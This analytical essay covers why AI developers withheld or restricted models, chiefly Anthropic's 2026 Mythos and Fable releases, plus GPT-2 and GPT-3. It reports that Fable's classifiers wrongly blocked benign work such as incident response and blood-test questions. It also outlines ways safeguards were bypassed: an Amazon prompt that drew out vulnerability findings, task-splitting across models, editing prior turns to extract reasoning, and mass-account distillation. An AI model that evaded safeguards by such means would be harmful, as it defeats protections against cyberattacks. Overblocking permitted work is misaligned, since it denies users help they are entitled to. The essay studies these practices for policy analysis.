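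Much of the difficulty lies in selecting the right section of code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort later ran six models three times each on the corrected FreeBSD code, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Corrected code looks unusually like faulty code, so the false alarm rate on other code would probably be lower. But across the thousands of sections in a large program, false alarms could still outnumber real flaws.

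In a harder version of the test, the security company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when the researchers pointed out the relevant section.

AISLE then built a simple system that scans a whole program in small pieces. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that this system repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with very small models, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE didn't claim that the system had rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells a product for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos "marketing hype", advises the company.

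In its first study, AISLE asked the models only to describe how they might build working exploits, not to build them. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for about 304 bytes of data, but the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 network requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though several suggested other methods that Fort didn't test. Fort accepts that Mythos may have a real advantage in this sort of invention.

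The marginal-risk argument for withholding Mythos Preview is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Skilled teams could already find many flaws with cheaper models and a good scanning system, but no public model was as good at turning those flaws into attacks.

### How a shortage of computing power limits access

When an AI company is short of chips, serving one customer means not serving another. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that this trade-off gave Anthropic a reason to limit access to Mythos Preview whether or not the model was dangerous. Anthropic was already struggling to run its existing models, and one that needed more computing power would have made the shortage worse.

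Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity and its existing models use 90. It introduces a model that needs five times as much computing per request. If customers move 1% of their requests to the new model, total use rises to 93.6 units. If they move 10%, it rises to 126 units, more than the company has.

The company can charge a high price, so that customers use the new model only for work that justifies it. This doesn't restrain subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, because an extra request costs them nothing. The company therefore caps each subscriber's use, and may lower the cap at busy times because it can't save unused overnight capacity for the next afternoon. It can also put new customers on a waiting list until more chips arrive.

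These measures all limit the quantity of use. A question about hacking needs no more computing than an equally long question about gardening, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why a company would block only the hacking question. A shortage is also no reason to check whether a customer is a criminal.

Anthropic was certainly short of computing power. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May, and it had to ration access, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Schneier suspected that the company might lack the computing power to share Mythos more widely, according to AI Directory's account of an interview with the Financial Times. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic responded to such suspicions by saying its motive was purely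 safety. The leaked draft makes it hard to accept that safety was the only motive, at least for the decision not to sell the model to everyone.

Stratechery adds another commercial reason: competitors can't easily distil a model they can't access. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A company that is only short of computing power doesn't have to select its customers individually. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens of output, raised the price if demand was too high, and left it out of subscriptions. The $100 million in free use is weak evidence against a shortage, because at Anthropic's rate of sales it was little more than a day's revenue.

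### Did usage caps rise when new capacity arrived?

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, giving it more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. The same day, it doubled how much paying subscribers could use its programming tool, Claude Code, in each five-hour period. It also stopped lowering the cap for individual subscribers at busy times, and raised the limits for businesses that connect their own software to its Opus models.

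The caps rose before all the SpaceX capacity was due to arrive, but Anthropic also credited other recent deals for the increase. The largest of these had yet to deliver most of their capacity. Amazon was to supply nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a five-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom would start to deliver in 2027. If a shortage of computing power keeps the caps down, they should rise again as this capacity arrives.

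OpenAI told investors in April that it had been adding computing capacity "rapidly and consistently" and had outpaced Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report that Stratechery quotes. This doesn't show that OpenAI raised its users' caps in response.

Anthropic didn't open Mythos Preview to the public when it raised the other caps in May. This is only weak evidence against a shortage of computing power as the main explanation, because the new capacity may have been enough to help existing customers but not to launch a model that is far more expensive to run.

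The public launch of a new model, Fable 5, on 9 June shows more clearly how a shortage of computing power limits access. Customers who paid per use had full access immediately. Subscribers had it at no extra charge for two weeks, after which they would have to pay for their use until Anthropic had "sufficient capacity" to include it in subscriptions again. The limit depended on how customers paid, not on who they were or what they asked.

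### The case that it was publicity

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it found little in his code. Stratechery called Anthropic's usual way of announcing models "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool", though it supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers could exploit it.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful the product is, and most people can't test the claim. The first organisations to receive Mythos Preview included some of the world's largest buyers of technology. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had filed confidential paperwork just over a week before the June launch, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

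Scarce computing power strengthens this argument. A company that can't supply a product widely loses few sales by withholding it and can gain a reputation for caution.

But Anthropic took risks that it would have avoided if it had wanted only publicity. It let AISI and dozens of other organisations use the model, and any of them could have reported that it was unimpressive, as Stenberg did. It also published the hashes of flaws that it would later have to reveal. The outside tests then confirmed a large improvement in exploit-building, so Anthropic did not invent the danger, though publicity may have influenced how it presented it.

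Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, a question that seems to help the cynics. Anthropic answered that Fable 5 had new filters for dangerous requests.

### Which explanations survive

The table compares what each explanation would lead us to expect with what happened.

| Event | Danger | Scarce computing power | Publicity |
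|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked draft made efficiency a condition of general release | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it | Doesn't predict it |
| Outside tests found a large gain in exploit-building | Predicts it | Doesn't predict it | Doesn't require it |
| OpenAI also kept unrestricted cyber models for vetted users | Predicts it | Explains it poorly, since OpenAI claimed to have more capacity | Possible, if both companies benefited |
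| Anthropic sold a similar model in June at a 60% lower price | Doesn't predict the price | Predicts it, if the model was cheaper to run | Doesn't predict the price |
| The public version filtered cyber requests | Predicts it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it poorly, since filters annoy customers |

OpenAI probably didn't just copy Anthropic. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a few companies in its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, and its Daybreak initiative increased funding for finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI was giving unrestricted cyber models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies.

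OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have had more computing power or been more willing to accept the risk. GPT-5.5 was also worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so OpenAI had less reason to withhold it.

The best evidence comes from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic launched on 9 June. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but the public got Fable 5 with a cyber filter, while Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without it. Fable 5 sometimes falls back to a weaker model, which saves a little computing power, but this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Danger can therefore explain why Anthropic treated the two groups differently, but a shortage of computing power can't. Anthropic still reserves the latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted defenders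 and life scientists.

This explains why the public couldn't use the model's hacking abilities, but not why, between April and June, the public couldn't use Mythos Preview to write a report or analyse a spreadsheet. Anthropic said this was because it hadn't yet built a filter to separate such work from hacking. On 28 May, it announced "swift progress" on stronger safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the June release was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

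But Anthropic had also gained computing capacity in May, and its new model was probably cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. Its price was 60% lower, although a company can cut its price without cutting its costs. Anthropic may have needed both a filter and a cheaper model before it could sell to everyone. In that case, missing safeguards did prevent an April release, but even a perfect filter wouldn't have been enough on its own.

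Anthropic hasn't published what Mythos Preview cost to run, how much spare capacity the company had in April or how much public demand it expected. Outsiders also lack records of the decision. It would be especially useful to know when the filter first met Anthropic's standard for release and when the company first had enough capacity for a public launch. The later date would show which obstacle delayed the release longer.

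## How the limits on Claude Fable 5 were tightened and then narrowed

Anthropic changed the limits on its Fable models several times between June and November 2026, and usually explained why. Some changes followed improved safeguards. Others followed a government order, complaints from users, or a decision to allow something Anthropic had chosen to block.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
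| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked and a large safety margin in cybersecurity |
| 11 June | Anthropic starts telling users when it redirects requests about building large AI models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber classifier, a day after the government lifts its controls |
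| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, which may search source code for vulnerabilities |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens its Mythos models to more verified security professionals |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, still with strong cyber and biology safeguards |

### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. They sent anything they flagged to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

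On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted this approach because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus, but somebody could apply the same skill to a dangerous one.

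This is a good reason to block questions about designing viruses, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 couldn't help somebody understand a blood test. Anthropic blocked that kind of help only to avoid delaying the launch.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. Outside researchers, offered a reward, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

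The safety margin affected people doing harmless work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security magazine, that the system had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. It includes incident response among the benign uses, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by the company's own definition.

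Lee's experience is compatible with Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback. If 2% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate would be only 2%.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it hoped to narrow the biology block as soon as possible. It didn't name an error rate or a date that would trigger the change, so outsiders could hold it to that goal but had no stated condition for when the block should be narrowed.

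### The hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Opus. The announcement didn't mention a further limit on help with building frontier AI models, and Anthropic at first redirected those requests without telling anyone. It made the redirection visible two days later, after AI researchers protested. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the overall limits on Fable 5 as unprecedented.

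Hiding a switch to a weaker model makes it harder to work out by trial and error what the filter catches, but it also misleads honest users. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to improve a training method, and unknowingly gets the weaker model's answer, may conclude that Fable is bad at AI research or spend a week on a poor suggestion.

The limit could serve safety or commerce. A developer that used Fable to build a rival model might release it without adequate safeguards, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its measures against distillation. The developer would also compete with Anthropic for customers. In the threshold rule for classifiers, a miss is supposed to be weighted by its harm to the world, but here some of the harm falls directly on Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the company gives to each part.

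The exceptions Anthropic is willing to make might help to distinguish its safety motives from its commercial ones. If safety were the only reason for the limits, Anthropic should be willing to exempt a competitor with safeguards as strong as its own. It should be willing to exempt a university group that publishes everything and sells nothing if its motives were purely commercial, even if others could use the group's results to build an unsafe model.

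The protections against copying have become stricter since June. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new programming accounts from editing Claude's side of an earlier conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. People were using this trick, which was publicly documented, to extract the reasoning. The rule does not yet apply to existing accounts, but Anthropic plans to extend it to everyone with future models. Blocking a known trick is a narrow measure with a clear technical purpose, but either technical necessity or organisational habit would lead a company to do it.

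### The export controls and the Amazon report

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it blocked access for everyone.

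The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which is an ordinary request from a programmer.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By the marginal-risk test, the answers in the Amazon report were no reason to withdraw Fable 5.

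The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders have to reconstruct the government's side. The best point in the government's favour is that a jailbreak can matter more than the answers it produces. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to search code for flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. Weaker models could find the same flaws, but someone could have used the technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

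The government also had less time than Anthropic. The company and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, and during that time officials knew that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic itself said that without those safeguards, the model could exploit software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Suspending Fable 5 inconvenienced many people, but the government could reverse that decision more easily than the damage from a serious cyberattack.

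These arguments support a pause while somebody checked the report, but they don't support using nationality to decide who lost access, since an American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one. The government probably chose nationality because export controls regulate foreigners' access to technology, and it could use them immediately.

Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so a government that consistently recalled models over such jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

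### The stricter classifier

To restore access, Anthropic worked with the government and other partners, including Amazon, and trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports the company's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known way of prompting the model and doesn't measure what share of all harmful requests the safeguards catch.

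The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore made Fable 5 less useful to programmers in order to block certain answers. By its own account, eight other models could give the same answers, so blocking them in Fable 5 can't have kept them from attackers.

Anthropic could still defend the classifier as part of the safety margin. If blocking some harmless requests makes dangerous ones harder for attackers to reach, a jailbreak that gets past those blocks may be worth fixing even when it has produced nothing dangerous. That argument is reasonable, but it needs an estimate of how often such jailbreaks lead to something worse, and Anthropic didn't offer one. Without that estimate, the same argument would justify blocking a little more harmless work after every narrow jailbreak.

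The simpler explanation is that Anthropic needed the government to let it sell the model again. Anthropic doesn't say that the classifier was a condition for lifting the controls, but it describes working closely with the government to build it. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they consider both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the new classifier probably didn't turn an unsafe model into a safe one.

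Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. Officials may have cared more about early access to the next model than about another filter on Fable 5.

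### The approved customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's experience in the same month suggests that the government's attitude mattered more than any weakness in Fable 5. O'Brien reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different safeguards, yet for part of June officials had a say in who could use the newest model from either company.

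Anthropic received a government order, while OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in principle have refused. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival to withdraw its best model, so it might not have felt very free to refuse. In both cases, a better classifier could have helped persuade officials, but the companies would still have needed their approval.

OpenAI didn't want government approval of individual customers for an entire model to become the long-term default, and at OpenAI it did not. In September the company restricted only Astra's full cybersecurity abilities.

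### The narrower biology classifier

Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. According to Anthropic, staff rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally reacted to harmful requests and to research that could be dangerous.

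As a result, Fable 5 could interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help with more clinical work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that virology, toxicology and other dual-use work remained blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the people who could most use a strong biology model gained very little.

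The company reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. The announcement didn't include a miss rate for either classifier, so readers can't tell whether the new one misses more dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier redirected 1,000 biology requests, one of which came from somebody planning an attack. If the new one redirects 150 of them, fallbacks have dropped by 85%, whether or not the attacker's request is among the 150.

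Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the reduction in all "biology-related fallbacks". By September, it described it as the reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a smaller reduction overall. For example, if such requests made up 60% of the original biology fallbacks and the rest stayed the same, an 85% reduction in them would cut the total by 51%.

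Retraining produced a different classifier, so this was more than a change of threshold. But much of the improvement probably came from changing the instructions. Anthropic had designed the launch version to block almost all biology, so it was working as intended when it redirected a question about cholesterol. The new version had to separate everyday biology from dangerous research, which is harder, and error rates on a fixed set of requests would have shown how well it did this.

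The dates fit technical need better than habit. Anthropic said in June that it would narrow the block, and it did so after spending several weeks on a replacement, even though Fable 5 was offline for almost three of those weeks. Complaints from users probably made the work more urgent, but they can't have been the only cause, because Anthropic had announced the plan on the day of the launch.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

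Anthropic made a similar claim about cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and that people using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These figures measure different things and needn't match, because an intervention can be a correct block.

Anthropic acknowledges that part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. It had deliberately blocked some of these searches on Fable 5 because the model might find flaws that other models couldn't. This policy change would have reduced the number of interventions even if the classifier hadn't improved.

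In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% reduction came from the new policy, so readers can't tell how much other interventions fell. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times in the same number of sessions. If 30 of the original interventions were for vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows, the others fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%. If 50 were for such searches, the others fell from 50 to 40, or by 20%.

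The new policy has a good technical justification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, compares the latest Mythos models with Claude Opus 5, which was already on sale to the public. The researchers turned off the safeguards to measure what each model could do.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-source software: trials in which the model found a vulnerability | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
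| Open-source software: trials in which the model took control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

All three models found vulnerabilities about equally often, but the Mythos models were much better at turning them into attacks. The safeguards on Opus 5 already let anybody search source code for vulnerabilities, so blocking this on Fable 5.1 would have kept little from attackers. Anthropic continued to block exploit-building, where the stronger model would give attackers more help. It also continued to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

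Anthropic had created part of this baseline itself by selling Opus 5 with vulnerability searches allowed. But other developers' models could also find many vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't depend only on Opus 5.

Before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to test the model on code with known flaws. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't treat this as a failure, because its policy now permits both. In June, the Amazon report of much the same behaviour had led to the suspension of Fable 5 and then to a stricter classifier. Weaker models could already do this in June, so the danger had changed little since then.

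The safety report contains evidence that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic sampled security-related conversations with older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. The defensive conversations included writing secure code and fixing known flaws, which Anthropic had never meant to block, so a policy on vulnerability searches can't fully explain the difference.

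Anthropic also tested whether the new classifiers missed more attacks. They scored perfectly on its set of harmful requests, so in cybersecurity the company did publish something close to a miss rate. But a test with a perfect score can't reveal small changes, and people who want help with a crime usually word their requests less plainly than the ones in a test.

A tougher test used an automated attacker that had to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. It could send the model up to 400 messages and go back to try another approach after each block. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. A better classifier should make fewer wrong blocks while resisting attacks about as well, so the claim of greater precision is probably true, even if it doesn't account for the whole 60%.

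Outside testers also found the safeguards hard to defeat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits, but never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers succeeded by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. The requests to Fable 5.1 didn't include the target or the purpose, so a classifier better at recognising harmful text would not have prevented these four successes.

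Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen the limits. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, had customers who wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The article quotes no error rates. It described the release as an effort to retain customers, at a time when many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock-market listing within weeks. This pressure helps explain the timing, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic allowed vulnerability searches but not exploits, since customers who test security for a living want both.

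### Verified users

Anthropic classes exploit development and penetration testing as high-risk because they imitate a real attack. It was keeping its block on them until it could better control who had access, so a better classifier alone couldn't end the block.

It already had a Cyber Verification Program for vetted users of some Opus and Sonnet models, but this had only one level of access and didn't include Mythos. On 6 October it expanded the programme to Mythos 5.1, and it has since added Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels:

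| Level | Who can apply | Work allowed | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in testing, building exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised testing | 25 |

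An individual has to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access also needs background checks and evidence of its work, such as staff certificates or a redacted test report. Approved users have to replace their access keys at least every seven days or stop using keys altogether, which makes a stolen key less useful. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Even at that level, it prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data.

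The programme is good evidence that the restriction on break-in testing was based on need. Anthropic named the missing control in July and gave verified testers access to a Mythos-class model once it had built that control. But the condition was vague. The company was already verifying security professionals for its weaker models, and outsiders can't tell whether the extra checks were essential for Mythos or Anthropic could have admitted some testers sooner.

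The exceptions also depend more on risk than on wealth. A volunteer who maintains free software can apply for Defense Access on any paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is harder for small firms to get, because the fastest ways to qualify require accreditations that established companies are more likely to have. A small firm can instead provide a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, but high demand and a shortage of reviewers have caused delays, and some testers are still waiting.

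The Defense Access programme offers help with incident response, even though Anthropic had classified this as a benign use that Fable's filters shouldn't block. Some defenders apparently still have to prove who they are to avoid being blocked by mistake.

Biologists waited longer for access. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access to the model's full biology abilities within weeks. By 1 September, twelve weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program and was still preparing to open enrolment to other scientists. The programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives participants access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, and keeps the cyber safeguards in place.

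Nationality also remained a barrier after the government lifted the export controls. Two months later, on 1 September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The June order no longer explained this restriction. It may have continued out of habit, but continuing government influence is the more likely reason, because Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more domestic and international partners.

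By 9 November, Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a 20% price cut for both models, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The public still gets Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and people who need cybersecurity or biology abilities for their work still have to apply for Mythos.

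## Whole models first withheld and then released, 2019 to 2024

When Anthropic tightened the limits on Fable 5, most people could usually still use the model for other work. In five earlier cases, a company withheld a whole model or its code from most people and later released it.

| Model | Limited from | Opened | Company's reason for the limit | Company's reason for opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
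| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | People might mass-produce deceptive or abusive text | No strong evidence of misuse, and a planned release in stages |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | November 2021 | Nobody could foresee all the uses | Progress with safeguards |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Spring 2022 | September 2022 | OpenAI was still learning how people would use and misuse it | Better filters and misuse detection |
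| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | March 2023, as the chatbot Bard | Google was testing that it was helpful and safe | Google wanted feedback from more people |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | November 2024 | A sister company was using it to develop drugs | Academics needed the code |

GPT-2, GPT-3 and LaMDA write text, DALL·E 2 makes images from written descriptions, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The reasons the companies gave for withholding these models don't fully explain their decisions, because what had changed by the time of release was often something else.

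### GPT-2: other people built the same model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would do.

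OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, in February. It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits.

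OpenAI hoped that detecting machine-written text would be one safeguard. In August it estimated that a detector in real use would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was too low to rely on detection alone.

A detector that is 99.9% accurate wrongly flags far fewer articles than one that is 95% accurate. Suppose a website publishes a million articles, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95%, it catches 950 machine-written articles and wrongly flags about 50,000 human-written ones. At 99.9%, it catches 999 and wrongly flags about 1,000.

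OpenAI released GPT-2 without the detector it had said was needed. The lack of a detector was still a technical obstacle, but it had become a weaker reason to withhold the model. OpenAI reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no misuse. People also rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

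The lack of known misuse is weak evidence, since the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but nobody had found extremists doing so.

The strongest reason for release was that other people could already build the model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained a copy of the full model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. On most tests the copy predicted text about as well as the original. The students put the weights online, and after that, withholding the original did very little to stop anyone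 who wanted to misuse such a model.

OpenAI had accepted this reasoning as early as May, when it released the second version partly because many others could train something similar. In November it acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". During those last months, the restriction was partly an experiment in how to publish AI research. OpenAI was also waiting for results from outside partners, which gave it some reason to finish the experiment.

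The restriction may even have slowed work on the missing safeguard, a reliable detector of generated text. OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on text from larger models, and it released the full model partly to help people build such detectors. Gokaslan and colleagues made the same argument for publishing their copy. But researchers already had some text to work with, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each size of model in May.

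Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a widespread complaint among language researchers that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to attract media attention. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some other AI researchers argued that the decision was a smart precaution. A wish for publicity could explain the dramatic announcement, but not why OpenAI later published evidence that its detector was inadequate.

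### GPT-3: a waiting list and three months of competition

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it offered the model through a programming interface, in a private test for approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off anyone who misused the model. OpenAI kept the test private because it couldn't anticipate all the consequences of the technology.

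In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list and credited "safety progress". It named several improvements from the previous year:

- InstructGPT models, which followed instructions better than the original GPT-3
- a version of the service designed to answer questions more truthfully
- a free filter that developers could use to catch harmful text.

OpenAI also said that it monitored use and reviewed applications before they went live. It had required the review since the private test began. Ending the waiting list let anyone in a supported country experiment with GPT-3, but a developer still needed approval to offer the public a product built on it.

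By then OpenAI had competition. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs let anyone who signed up use Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model it described as slightly larger than GPT-3. In a test for VentureBeat, Jurassic-1 Jumbo answered 55% of 157 quiz questions correctly, compared with 73% for GPT-3, and AI21 hadn't yet set a commercial price. The Canadian company Cohere put its models on general sale on 15 November (VentureBeat, 2021). OpenAI dropped its waiting list three days later.

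OpenAI can't have developed all those safeguards in the three days after Cohere's launch, so the launch didn't cause them, but OpenAI could easily have brought its announcement forward in that time. AI21's launch came three months before the change, which was long enough for OpenAI to plan all of it as a response. If a company has finished its safeguards but sees no hurry to open access, a rival's launch can determine the date, even though the safeguards made opening possible.

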